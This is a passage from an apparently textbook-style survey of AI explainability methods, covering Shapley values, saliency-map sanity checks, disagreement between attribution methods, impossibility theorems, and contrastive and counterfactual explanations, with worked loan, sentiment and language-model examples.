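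The interventional version is easy to interpret for a linear model. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) gives the score of feature i as

βᵢ × (xᵢ − μᵢ)

where βᵢ is the feature's coefficient, xᵢ its value and μᵢ its average. The seven unused features in the diabetes model have coefficients of zero, so they score zero. Sundararajan and Najmi recommend a related method, Baseline Shapley, which replaces an absent feature with its value in one chosen input. It also gives the seven features zero.

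Both remedies leave the user to choose a baseline. If a loan model has a positive coefficient for income, an applicant's income of £40,000 gets a positive score when compared with the average for all applicants (£35,000), but a negative score when compared with the average for approved applicants (£60,000). The second comparison seems better for explaining a refusal, but the mathematics doesn't require it.

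The scores also depend on which output we explain. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) examines whether Shapley scores agree across a model's log-odds, probability and final decision. In the two-word model, "good" scores +0.05 for the probability of "positive", one ninth the size of the score for "not". If we instead explain the label, counting "positive" as 1, "negative" as 0 and a tie as 0.5, "good" scores +0.25, one third the size of the −0.75 for "not".

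That +0.25 illustrates another objection. If "not" is present, the label is "negative" with or without "good", so "not" alone guarantees the label. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) calls a feature irrelevant if it belongs to no minimal set of features that guarantees the prediction, and shows that irrelevant features can have nonzero Shapley values while relevant ones have values of zero. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves, for functions of any number of yes-or-no features, that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones. These results are a problem for anyone who uses Shapley values to find out what guarantees a decision. They are less of a problem for someone who wants to divide a change in output among the features, since "good" does affect the label when "not" is missing.

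### Maps that survive a scrambled network

Importance scores for an image are usually shown as a saliency map, in which the brightest pixels are the most important. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether such maps depend on the model at all. In one test they replaced a network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the maps before and after. In another they trained a network on images with shuffled labels. It memorised more than 95% of its training images but did no better than chance on new ones. If a method produces the same map for this network as for a properly trained one, the map can't explain what the properly trained network learned about the labels.

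*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) reports that only two methods fully passed a test in which researchers randomised a network's layers to check that the explanations changed. These were the plain gradient and GradCAM, which uses gradients at a late layer of the network. Maps from guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients during the backward pass, hardly changed however many layers the researchers randomised. They resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses neither the model nor its training data. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers were randomised, but the signs of the scores no longer matched the original, and the rank correlation between the signed maps fell to about zero.

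Later work disputed several of these verdicts. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, report a reply showing that integrated gradients passes if the test keeps the signs of the scores. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of images biased the results. A picture of a single centred digit gives a map little to highlight except the digit, whether or not the network has learned anything. Yona and Greenfeld made pairs of photographs, such as an espresso beside a baboon, in which only one of the two determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for a network trained on this task, but both objects for networks without that training, so the method does depend on the model.

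Binder and colleagues also found that the check gives better scores when the maps before and after randomisation are less similar, so a method that produces pure noise would score well. Randomising the upper layers also leaves much of the network's behaviour intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, random layers above them won't either, so a faithful map should leave the lake dark both before and after randomisation. When Binder and colleagues blurred parts of images and measured the effect on the output, guided backpropagation and several forms of relevance propagation clearly outperformed the plain gradient.

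These critics undermine the case for using the check to rank methods, though none rejects the principle that an explanation should depend on the model. Yona and Greenfeld add that the check may be so easy to pass that it can't separate good methods from bad ones. All of this evidence comes from image classifiers, so it applies only indirectly to scores for words.

### When methods contradict each other

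For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two almost always used more than one method to explain the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Nearly all said that the raw numbers from different methods aren't comparable. They compared which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign.

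Krishna and colleagues turned these criteria into six measures. The first four compare the k features with the largest absolute scores, and the last two compare a set of features the user chooses. The right-hand column compares occlusion with Shapley's method on the review "not good", with k = 2. Occlusion gives "not" a score of −0.8 and "good" a score of −0.3, while Shapley's method gives them −0.45 and +0.05.

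| Measure | What it calculates | Occlusion and Shapley |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Feature agreement | share of the top k that both explanations include | 1 |
| Rank agreement | share that both place at the same rank | 1 |
| Sign agreement | share that both include with the same sign | 0.5 |
| Signed rank agreement | share with the same rank and the same sign | 0.5 |
| Rank correlation | Spearman correlation between the two rankings | 1 |
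| Pairwise rank agreement | share of feature pairs in the same order | 1 |

They then compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient methods on real data. One data set, COMPAS, describes criminal defendants by seven features, and a neural network predicted each defendant's risk category. Ten of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for multiple defendants. Disagreement was worse on news articles, where each word is a feature. Among the top 11 words, about a quarter of an average text, most pairs of methods had a rank agreement below 0.1. On images, LIME and Kernel SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when they scored large regions. The correlation was only 0.001 between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, when they scored single pixels.

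Sampling noise is an unlikely cause of the disagreement, because Krishna and colleagues used enough samples for the scores to settle. Some disagreement is expected because the methods measure different things. On the COMPAS data, the plain gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and integrated gradients agreed strongly with the gradient multiplied by the input, but the two pairs disagreed with each other. The first pair measures how fast the output would change as a feature changes, and the second measures how much the feature has contributed relative to a baseline. For example, in a linear model, a feature with a coefficient of 5 and a value of 0 correctly gets a gradient of 5 and, with a baseline of 0, a contribution of 0.

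That defence helps only people who know which quantity they need. In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which one they would rely on. When participants saw a disagreement, they chose Kernel SHAP 67% of the time it was an option and gradient times input 7% of the time. About a third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or publication date, and another third appealed to their own intuition about the features. Choosing by intuition favours plausible explanations, so people looking for strange reasoning in a model would tend to miss it. Of the fourteen participants who had met disagreements in their own work, seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve the conflict, and only two proposed measuring which explanation was more faithful.

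*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) makes agreement between explanation methods one of the goals of training the model. This could help if it produces models that are simpler near each input. But agreement alone is weak evidence of faithfulness, because two methods can make the same mistake.

### A limit on SHAP and integrated gradients

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that some scores can be useless for certain questions even when they are computed perfectly. Their theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear, such as SHAP and integrated gradients. In a complete method, the scores add up to the change in output from the baseline. In a linear method, if the features don't interact, each one gets the score it would get as the only feature.

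Suppose a lender's model uses only income, and gives an approval probability of 0.2 at a baseline of £20,000 and 0.5 at the applicant's income of £40,000. Completeness fixes the score for income at 0.3. But at £40,000 the probability may still be rising, or it may be falling after a peak at £35,000. The score is 0.3 either way, so the applicant can't tell from it whether earning slightly more would help. Linearity extends the argument to models with many features.

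The proof depends on two assumptions. First, the feature can take a continuous range of values around its actual value, and the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood that the user is asking about. Second, the class of possible models includes models that combine any behaviour inside that neighbourhood with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this second condition. Under these assumptions, for any two local behaviours, such as rising and falling, there is a model with each behaviour, and both models give the feature the same score.

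Anyone who tries to tell rising models from falling ones by the score alone therefore faces the limit

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Here specificity is the chance of recognising a rising model, and sensitivity is the chance of recognising a falling one, each in the worst case over all models of that kind. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, which already reaches the limit.

This is a worst-case result, and scores might be more reliable on trained models, but Bilodeau and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that. First, they prove that for curves of the form axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a normal distribution, the sign of the score differs from the sign of the slope between a quarter and half of the time under certain baselines. Second, they trained networks on five tabular and three image data sets and moved single features up and down by as much as 10% of their range. They then checked whether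 the scores predicted which direction raised the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did clearly better than guessing on images.

The choice of baseline also mattered in the experiments. Integrated gradients generally did worse with a baseline of zero for every feature, which was the average for the tabular data, than with a baseline of every feature at its minimum. A user could not have known in advance which baseline would work better.

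The theorem concerns small changes to features with many possible values, such as income. It doesn't directly apply to scores for deleted words, because a word is either present or absent. The same kind of error can still occur with these scores. For example, the Shapley score for "good" is positive, which is the wrong sign for the word's effect in "not good".

Several things remain possible. The methods recover the behaviour of linear models correctly, and the plain gradient is reliable for sufficiently small changes. For larger changes, the user can run the model repeatedly on altered inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues show that a test with n such runs never raises a false alarm about a feature the model ignores, and detects a feature that matters with probability

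1 − (1 − 2ε / Lδ)ⁿ

where ε is the smallest change in output that counts, δ is how far the feature may move, and L is the fastest rate at which the output can change. With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and L = 1, five runs give a probability of 0.92. The cost grows exponentially with the number of features varied together, and ten features at these settings need roughly 20,000 runs. That is cheap for a small loan model and expensive for a large language model.

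### Small changes to the input

Importance scores can change sharply when the input changes only slightly. If a model outputs the larger of two numbers, the gradient assigns all the importance to the second number for the input (1.00, 1.01) and to the first for (1.01, 1.00), though the output is 1.01 both times. Adebayo and colleagues cite two research groups, led by Ghorbani and by Kindermans, that found ways to manipulate saliency maps.

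Unstable scores are unsettling for users, but in this example they describe the model correctly. A faithful explanation has to change quickly wherever the model does. Making the scores change more smoothly can also make them less useful. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a proof by Fokkema and co-workers that methods whose scores vary continuously with the input can fail to show people close to the boundary between two outcomes how to change the decision.

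Some evaluations nevertheless treat stability as a merit in itself. In *A Unified Framework with Novel Metrics for Evaluating the Effectiveness of XAI*, Mersha, Yigezu and colleagues (2025) compared five techniques on five language models that classified film reviews and tweets. They measured robustness by masking, replacing or removing words and averaging the change in the scores of the remaining words. Displaying the model's attention weights, which determine how strongly each word draws on the others, did best on this measure. LIME scored well on several measures, and relevance propagation was best at giving different scores for different classes.

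A method that gave every word the same fixed score would be perfectly robust, so robustness can't establish faithfulness. Attention also achieved nearly perfect "consistency", but a technique that displays the models' attention weights is bound to do well on this measure, because Mersha and colleagues define it by comparing differences in a technique's scores with differences in those weights.

### Language models with memories and drafts

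Scores computed by deleting parts of a prompt can be too low when the language model learned the same information in training. For example, a model may name Warsaw as Marie Curie's birthplace even after the sentence stating it is deleted from the prompt. That sentence then gets a score near zero, even if the model relied on it when it was there. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) tested attribution methods on a data set of biographies by removing the sentences each method had selected, having the model write again, and checking whether the new text still implied the original statement. Removal had only a limited effect for every method, which the paper attributes to the models' ability to write plausible text from memory.

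Feature-importance scores can also mislead when a model writes out its reasoning before answering. Suppose a prompt says that Anna was born in 1980 and that Ben is four years younger. The model writes "Ben was born in 1984" and uses that date in its answer. If a method deletes "1980" from the prompt but keeps the written step, the answer may not change, and "1980" will seem unimportant.

*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) addresses this by tracing influence through the text the model has already generated. On two data sets, with eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models, the graphs improved on scoring the prompt directly in all 40 comparisons, by 11% on average. On mathematics problems, the average gain across four models was 16%. These figures come from tests that alter the input, so they share those tests' weaknesses. Still, the graphs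 improved results with all five underlying attribution methods, which suggests that direct scores were leaving out real influence.

### What people read into the scores

Even specialists draw conclusions that the scores don't support. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a 2021 *Nature* article on eligibility for cancer trials, in which Liu and co-workers concluded that criteria with Shapley values close to zero had no effect on the measure of patient survival. The conclusion may be true, but it doesn't follow, because a model can be sensitive to a feature that scores zero. Running the model with and without each criterion would have shown directly whether it had an effect.

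One of the data scientists whom Krishna and colleagues interviewed had seen two explanations of the same prediction by the same model. In the first, bankruptcy counted towards refusing a loan, and in the second it counted against refusal. The data scientist was willing to trust the prediction on the first explanation but not on the second, even though the first merely matched what a person would expect.

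Krishna and colleagues also summarise discouraging evidence from wider research on users. Kaur and co-workers found that data scientists didn't understand popular interpretability tools well and couldn't use them effectively to debug models. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and co-workers found that models meant to be interpretable without a separate explanation method can make people worse at noticing and correcting the models' mistakes.

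## What do contrastive explanations add, and where do they fail?

Importance scores explain an output without comparing it to what the model could have produced instead, but people who ask why something happened often expected something else. Miller (2018), in *Contrastive Explanation*, imagines a classifier that labels a photograph as a crow based on features that include the beak, feathers and wings. Someone who asks why the label was "crow" rather than "magpie" already knows that the animal is a bird, and needs to know which features of a magpie it lacks, such as white colouring.

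The philosopher Peter Lipton (1990) called the event that happened the "fact" and the alternative the "foil". He proposed that a good explanation cites something that helped cause the fact and has no counterpart in the foil's case. Miller's survey of philosophy and psychology, *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), illustrates this with a model that identifies arthropods. An animal's six legs can explain why the model chose "beetle" rather than "spider". Flies also have six legs, so explaining why it chose "beetle" rather than "fly" requires a different feature, such as the number of eyes.

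The survey concludes that people's why-questions are nearly always contrastive, even when they don't state the foil. "Because she was hot" is a good answer to "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" if the foil is leaving it closed, but a poor one if the foil is turning on the air conditioning, since being hot would explain that equally well.

Not everyone accepts this. Van Bouwel and Weber, whom the survey discusses, argue that some questions come from plain curiosity and have no foil. Temple argued that "why P rather than Q?" just means "why P and not Q?", which needs no special theory. Lipton replied that answering Temple's version requires much more, a full account of why P happened and another of why Q didn't. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) reports a similar doubt from Ruben, who thought that traditional theories of explanation could handle contrasts. Many users have a foil in mind,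 so designers of explanation methods don't need to settle this dispute.

The name "contrastive explanation" refers to two techniques. One scores input features, as importance methods do, but for the gap between the model's actual output (the fact) and an alternative output (the foil). The other searches for a counterfactual, which is an alternative input that makes the model produce the foil. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) points out that people often conflate the two. They are easier to tell apart when a model has many possible outputs than when it has only two.

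Miller also describes questions that compare two actual cases, such as why a lender refused one applicant but approved another. Baseline Shapley, an importance method, can already answer these. It uses the approved applicant's record as the baseline and divides the gap between the model's two outputs among the fields in which the applicants differ.

### Scoring features for the gap between fact and foil

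GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, completes "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". In *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, Yin and Neubig (2022) found that ordinary importance scores usually single out the word just before the prediction, here "from". That word matters because the verb after it must end in "-ing". But "crying" and "walking" also end in "-ing", so "from" can't explain why the model preferred "barking" to either of them.

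Their remedy is to compute a word's effect on the fact and subtract its effect on the foil. For occlusion, the contrastive score of a word w in a text x is

[q(fact | x) − q(fact | x₋w)] − [q(foil | x) − q(foil | x₋w)]

where q is the model's score for a possible next word and x₋w is the text with w blanked out. Some invented numbers show what the subtraction does. The first three columns give each word's effect on the score of a possible next word, and the last two give the contrastive scores.

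| Input word | "barking" | "crying" | "walking" | "barking" over "crying" | "barking" over "walking" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "stop" | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| "dog" | 2 | −1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| "from" | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

"From" has the largest ordinary score and no contrastive score. The real scores for GPT-2 showed a similar pattern, with "dog" favouring "barking" over "crying" and "stop" favouring "barking" over "walking".

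Gradient methods adapt in the same way, by differentiating the score of "barking" minus the score of "crying" rather than the score of "barking" alone. On long inputs, this takes much less compute than occlusion. Shapley values adapt just as easily, because the additivity axiom lets us subtract the foil's values from the fact's.

Yin and Neubig first tested the scores on grammar. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", "teenagers" rules out "herself", so a good explanation should rank "teenagers" highly. Across five grammatical phenomena, contrastive scores were generally better at finding such words than ordinary scores, which sometimes did no better than random numbers. The advantage tended to be larger when the deciding word was further from the prediction. This test assumes that the model relies on the words a grammarian would point to, so it measures plausibility at least as much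 as faithfulness.

They then asked ten graduate students in machine learning to guess which of two easily confused words GPT-2 had preferred. The students made 4,000 guesses over 20 word pairs, each time seeing one of four kinds of explanation or none. GPT-2 was wrong in half of the sentences, so students couldn't do well just by choosing the correct word.

| Explanation shown | Correct guesses | Correct when GPT-2 was wrong | Rated useful |
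| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 61.4% | 48.3% | – |
| Gradient times input | 64.0% | 49.8% | 62.1% |
| Contrastive gradient times input | 65.6% | 52.3% | 63.9% |
| Occlusion | 63.1% | 47.3% | 46.5% |
| Contrastive occlusion | 64.6% | 52.3% | 64.9% |

Making the scores contrastive raised the students' accuracy by about one and a half percentage points for each method. Yin and Neubig report that both of these small gains are statistically significant. With occlusion, the students' opinion of the explanations rose far more than their accuracy. The students saw an explanation of the same prediction they were guessing, so the study shows that contrastive scores contain clues to that prediction, but leaves open whether people learn anything from them about the model's behaviour on other inputs.

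### Removing what the fact and foil have in common

A classifier's final layer offers another way to isolate a contrast. Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability*, start from the vector h that a network computes for a text. Each label has its own weight vector w, and the label's score is the dot product of w and h. Only one direction in that space affects the gap between two labels:

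u = w(fact) − w(foil)

They project h onto u, which discards everything that supports both labels equally:

C(h) = (u·h / u·u) × u

Suppose a biography has the vector (2, 1), where the first number stands for medical vocabulary and the second for words about teeth. The weights are (3, 1) for "dentist", (3, 0) for "surgeon" and (0, 0) for "accountant". For "dentist" rather than "surgeon", the difference in weights, u, is (0, 1) and the projection is (0, 1), which removes the medical vocabulary. For "dentist" rather than "accountant", u is (3, 1) and the projection is (2.1, 0.7), which is mostly medical vocabulary. Neither projection changes the gap between the two labels' scores.

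One contrastive method measures how much a feature contributes to the model's choice between two answers by removing the feature and comparing the chosen answer's share of their combined probability before and after. If a model gives "paralegal" 0.6 and "attorney" 0.2, the share of "paralegal" is 0.75. If removing the person's name and pronouns brings both probabilities to 0.3, the share falls to 0.5, so the effect of the name and pronouns is 0.25.

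This measure can show which alternative a feature counts against. When a model judged whether one sentence follows from another, shared words had an effect of 0.433 in favor of "follows" over "neutral", but only 0.006 in favor of "follows" over "contradicts". On a set of biographies with 27 professions, information about gender had its largest effect on the choice of "paralegal" over "attorney". Men made up 9% of the paralegals in the data and 62% of the attorneys. An ordinary score could have shown that gender influenced the label "paralegal", but not that it mainly helped rule out one similar profession.

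The size of such effects depends heavily on how one removes the feature. When Jacovi and colleagues erased gender from the vector, the effect for "paralegal" over "attorney" was 0.804. When they masked names and pronouns in the text instead, the average was about 0.105. The two procedures remove different information. Erasure removes only what a linear formula can detect in the final layer, so an effect of zero wouldn't prove that earlier layers didn't use gender.

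### How much does the contrast change?

Contrastive scores add little if they nearly always match ordinary ones. Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues (2023) compared the two in *Rather a Nurse than a Physician*, using classifiers built from three kinds of language model. When there were only two labels, the scores were almost the same, with a correlation above 0.99.

In the two-word sentiment model, the ordinary occlusion scores for "negative" on the review "not good" are 0.8 for "not" and 0.3 for "good". The contrastive scores are exactly twice as large, 1.6 and 0.6, because any probability that "negative" loses goes to "positive". The ordinary scores therefore already reflected the comparison with the foil, "positive".

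With more labels, the agreement between contrastive and ordinary scores depended on the model. The table shows the range of their rank correlations across three sizes of each model.

| Model | Five medical professions | Eight classes of animal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RoBERTa | 0.88 to 0.93 | 0.97 to 0.99 |
| GPT-2 | 0.74 to 0.78 | 0.70 to 0.86 |
| T5 | 0.38 to 0.62 | 0.54 to 0.79 |

Of the three models, only T5 produced its label as text, which fits Yin and Neubig's view that contrast matters more for models that generate language. Eberle and colleagues also found, most clearly for RoBERTa, that the two sets of scores differed more when the model's top two labels had similar probabilities. Those are probably the cases in which a user would ask about the second most probable label.

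Eberle and colleagues also tested the claim that people explain things contrastively. One group of annotators marked the words in 100 biographies that showed why the person was, say, a nurse, and another marked the words that showed why the person was a nurse rather than a physician. Annotators marked about eight words per biography for the plain question and four for the contrastive one. In one surgeon's biography, they marked "medical degree" only for the plain question. But agreement between the two groups was about as high as agreement within each group, and contrastive model scores matched people's choices no better than ordinary scores did. The researchers conclude that people don't necessarily explain contrastively.

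That conclusion counts against the argument that contrastive scores are better because they resemble human explanations. It is weaker evidence against Lipton's theory, because someone who drops half of the evidence when given a foil is doing roughly what he described, and the words that remain will overlap with the longer list. The professions were also few and fairly distinct, and Eberle and colleagues acknowledge that hundreds of closely related labels might give a different result.

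### Searching for an edited input

The second technique gives people an input, such as "good" instead of "not good", on which the model would have answered differently. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) give the example of a refused borrower who earned £30,000 and would have received the loan with an income of £45,000. They wanted explanations that help people understand a decision, contest it or get a better one next time, without having to know how the model works.

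Their method searches for an input x′ that is close to the original x and gives a chosen output y′. It minimises

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term penalises a wrong output, and d measures how far x′ is from x. The search raises λ until the output is close enough to the target. It starts from several random points and keeps the best result. The next-best results can serve as alternative explanations.

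This is the same calculation that produces adversarial examples, which are inputs altered very slightly to fool a model. It is efficient because neural networks are differentiable. Whoever runs this version of the search needs access to the model's internals, though the person who receives the explanation does not.

Words can't change by small amounts as an income can, so text needs a different kind of search. MiCE, which Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020), in *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)*, describe, uses a second language model as an editor:

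1. Take ordinary texts and mask the words with the largest gradients for the label. Train the editor to fill the gaps, given the masked text and the label.
2. To explain a new prediction, mask part of the text, give the editor the foil as the label, and generate several ways to fill the gaps.
3. Run the original model on the results. Vary the share of masked words to find a small edit that produces the foil, and continue from the best candidates if none succeeds.

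In one example, a letter to Ann mentions meeting her "at the train station", and a model predicts that she will travel by train. To change the prediction to the foil, "on foot", MiCE replaces "the train station" with "your home on foot" and "Our town is small" with "Our house is small". The first edit identifies the phrase behind the prediction, but does so by writing the foil into the letter. The second looks like a by-product of the editor filling in words that fit the context.

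Ross and colleagues measured validity, the share of cases in which the edit produces the foil, and minimality, which they defined as the number of word changes divided by the length of the text. Every edit to film reviews worked, with an average change of 17% of the text. On multiple-choice questions, about 92% worked and the average change was 33%. Reviews averaged about 230 tokens, so a typical edit changed roughly 40, which is a lot to read as an explanation. Each edit took about 15 seconds to find. When the editor masked random words instead of those with large gradients, the average change to reviews rose from 17% to 26%. This is some evidence that gradient scores, despite their faults, locate words that matter.

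Polyjuice, by Tongshuang Wu and co-workers (2021), is a version of GPT-2 that rewrites sentences in eight ways, which *Improving Classifier Robustness through Active Generation of Pairwise Counterfactuals* (2023) lists as negation, changing quantifiers, swapping words, changing the meaning of a phrase, inserting, deleting, restructuring and shuffling. Users can also blank out the part they want changed. The survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) explains that the rewrites become explanations only when someone runs the model being explained on them and keeps those that change its prediction most. Because that model takes no part in writing them, the survey questions how far Polyjuice's output is grounded in it. That objection seems too strong for a rewrite that passes the filter, since anyone can confirm that it changes the model's answer. But the filter can only choose among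 the rewrites Polyjuice produces, so it may miss a much smaller edit that would also change the answer.

Polyjuice also has practical limits. It was trained on pairs of original and edited sentences, and *TIGTEC* (2023) points out that such pairs don't exist for every task. In *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing* (2022), some of Polyjuice's rewrites still contained the placeholder for a blank.

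Some edits add a feature instead of changing or removing one. Dhurandhar and co-workers (2018) build explanations partly from "pertinent negatives", features that must be absent for the model to make its prediction. The two-word model classifies the review "good" as positive, but adding "not" would flip the prediction, so the absence of "not" is part of the reason for it. Importance scores for the words in the review can't show this, because "not" isn't one of them.

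Free-text replies also have no label to flip. CELL (Luss et al., 2024) lets the user choose a score that compares two replies, for instance on whether one contradicts the other. It then looks for a small change to the prompt that makes the reply differ enough on that score. As with the scalarizers in MExGen, the user has to decide which aspect of a reply to explain.

All of these searches run the model on the edited input, so they can discard any edit that doesn't change the output. When a language model writes a counterfactual for its own answer, the edit usually isn't guaranteed to change that answer.

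### The distance measure picks the winner

Which edit is smallest depends on how size is measured. Suppose a model refuses an applicant who earns £30,000 and has spent two years in the same job, but would approve the applicant with either an income of £45,000 or six years in the job. If the search compares raw numbers, the change of four years is far smaller than the change of 15,000 pounds, but only because of the units chosen.

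Wachter and colleagues therefore divide each change by a typical spread for that field:

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance of field k's values from their median in the data. If this is £10,000 for income and two years for employment, the income route has a distance of 1.5 and the employment route a distance of 2, so the applicant hears about income. If another lender uses the same model for the same applicant, but its customers have more varied work histories, with a deviation of four years, the employment route has a distance of 1 and the applicant hears about employment instead.

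The choice also had large effects on a real network, which Wachter and colleagues trained to predict law students' first-year results from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores. For one student with a grade average of 3.7 and an exam score of 48, the network predicted a result above the mean. The researchers asked what changes to the student's data would have lowered the prediction to the mean.

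| Distance measure | Grade average | Exam score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Squared changes in raw units | −1.6 | 45.9 |
| Squared changes, scaled by spread | 3.5 | 33.1 |
| Absolute changes, scaled by MAD | 3.7 | 32.4 |

The first measure reaches an impossible grade average because grades have a much narrower range than exam scores, so even a large change in grades counts as small. Squaring the changes favours many small changes over one large one. Using absolute changes tends to leave most fields unchanged, so the last explanation is the easiest to state: with an exam score of 32.4, the prediction would have been average.

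Even with a fixed measure, two different edits can be equally small. The usual solution, which Wachter and colleagues also propose, is to offer several. A person who can't change one field may be able to change another, and a varied set shows more about how the model behaves. But someone still has to decide how many edits to show and which to leave out, so a lender with something to hide could show only the least embarrassing ones, even though each is accurate.

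### Impossible edits and bad advice

The basic search doesn't ensure that x′ is realistic. In the law school data, race could only be 0 or 1, but the search produced values such as 0.3 and −0.4 until Wachter and colleagues restricted it to the two permitted ones. Images are harder because there is no simple rule for which arrangements of pixels could be real photographs. The smallest edit to an image may also be invisible, and so explain nothing to the person looking at it. Wachter and colleagues concluded that a counterfactual must be possible as well as close to the original input, and that counterfactuals weren't yet reliable explanations for images.

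Methods for text try to solve this by requiring fluent edits. Ross and colleagues checked fluency by measuring how well a language model could predict the words of each text, and the edited texts scored almost the same as the originals. But requiring fluency can also hide faults. If adding a comma flips a model's answer, that is the smallest edit, and it accurately shows a real weakness. A method that favors natural rewrites may replace a whole sentence instead, making the model look more sensible than it is. The strange edit is therefore more useful to a developer looking for faults, though the natural one will usually be more useful to the public.

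A realistic edit can still be poor advice. In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2020) argue that changes to a model's inputs don't correspond neatly to things people can do. The borrower who needs to earn £45,000 may have to change jobs, which would reset their length of employment to zero and may lead to another refusal. The lender may also have replaced the model by the time the borrower applies again. In a diabetes example from Wachter and colleagues, a woman learns what insulin level would have given her a different risk score, but the explanation doesn't tell her how to reach that level.

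Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats the fields as independent, but they argue that this is reasonable when a counterfactual is used to help people check their records for errors. If a lender has recorded the wrong income, correcting it doesn't affect the length of employment. They also argue that a full causal model of people's lives would be very difficult to build and explain. These arguments support using counterfactuals to describe a decision but don't justify presenting them as a plan, one of the three purposes that Wachter and colleagues proposed.

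### What a counterfactual can conceal

A counterfactual that changes someone's race shows that the decision depended on race. In the law school example, the restricted search changed the race of both black students to white, along with other fields, but never changed the race of the three white students. Wachter and colleagues warn against concluding that race was irrelevant to the predictions for those three, because a counterfactual describes only some of the facts a decision depends on.

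A dishonest developer can exploit the search for counterfactuals. Slack and colleagues, who had already fooled LIME and SHAP, showed in *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (2021) how to train a model whose counterfactuals look equally demanding for two groups. But a slight change to the starting record leads the search to a much easier route for one group. For example, men and women might both be told they need another £10,000, while men who change one minor detail of their application are told they need only £2,000.

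Unlike the attack on LIME and SHAP, this one leaves every individual statement true. The extra £10,000 really would change the decision, and anyone with access to the model can confirm that by running it once. But the explanation falsely implies that no smaller change would work. Proving that a change is the smallest would require ruling out every smaller one. Starting the search from many random points makes this attack harder, but doesn't guarantee that the search finds the smallest change.

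### Necessary and sufficient features

Counterfactuals and importance scores describe the same model, so it should be possible to relate them. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal et al., 2021) does this using the ideas of necessity and sufficiency. A feature is necessary for an output if changing that feature alone can change the output. It is sufficient if the output stays the same as long as that feature does, however the other features change.

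In the two-word model, "not" is necessary and sufficient for the answer "negative", and "good" is neither. "Good" still gets nonzero importance scores, because those scores measure changes in probability, including changes too small to flip the answer.

Importance scores can also be identical for models that work quite differently. For example, two hypothetical models might each answer "negative" with a probability of 0.9, one for the review "dull, awful" and the other for "fell flat". Either word is enough for the first model to give that answer, while the second requires the full phrase. If the required words are missing, both models give "negative" a probability of 0.4 and answer "positive".

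| | "dull, awful" | "fell flat" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shapley value of each word | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Fall in probability when one word is deleted | 0 | 0.5 |
| Rise above the empty review when one word is kept | 0.5 | 0 |
| Deletions needed to flip the answer | 2 | 1 |

In "dull, awful", either word alone is sufficient for the prediction, so neither is necessary. In "fell flat", both words are necessary and neither is sufficient alone. Counterfactuals can distinguish these cases, unlike the Shapley values. For "fell flat", changing either word reverses the prediction, so there are two equally small counterfactuals that attribute it to different words. This is one way competing counterfactuals arise. For "dull, awful", a search that may delete only one word finds no counterfactual, and a user might wrongly infer that neither word matters.

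Mothilal and colleagues used counterfactual searches to test feature-importance scores on records such as loan applications. They restricted which fields the search could change, and found that the features LIME and SHAP ranked highest were often neither necessary nor sufficient for the model's prediction. This doesn't make the scores wrong, because they weren't designed to measure either property.

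The distinction also explains why the two common faithfulness checks conflict. Deleting the chosen words tests whether they were necessary, while keeping only those words tests whether they were sufficient. In "dull, awful" or "fell flat", no single word can pass both checks, however the words are ranked. A loan applicant who suspects discrimination wants to know whether race was necessary for the refusal, while one who wants a loan next year needs to know what change would be sufficient for approval. An importance score doesn't reliably show either.

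## How can a model's own explanation be tested against a computed one?

Calling a word important, or proposing an edit that would change the answer, amounts to a prediction about how the model responds to other inputs. Researchers can check that prediction by running the model, whether an algorithm or the model itself produced the explanation. A comparison of the two has five steps:

1. Choose a model, a prompt and a set of inputs, and keep them fixed.
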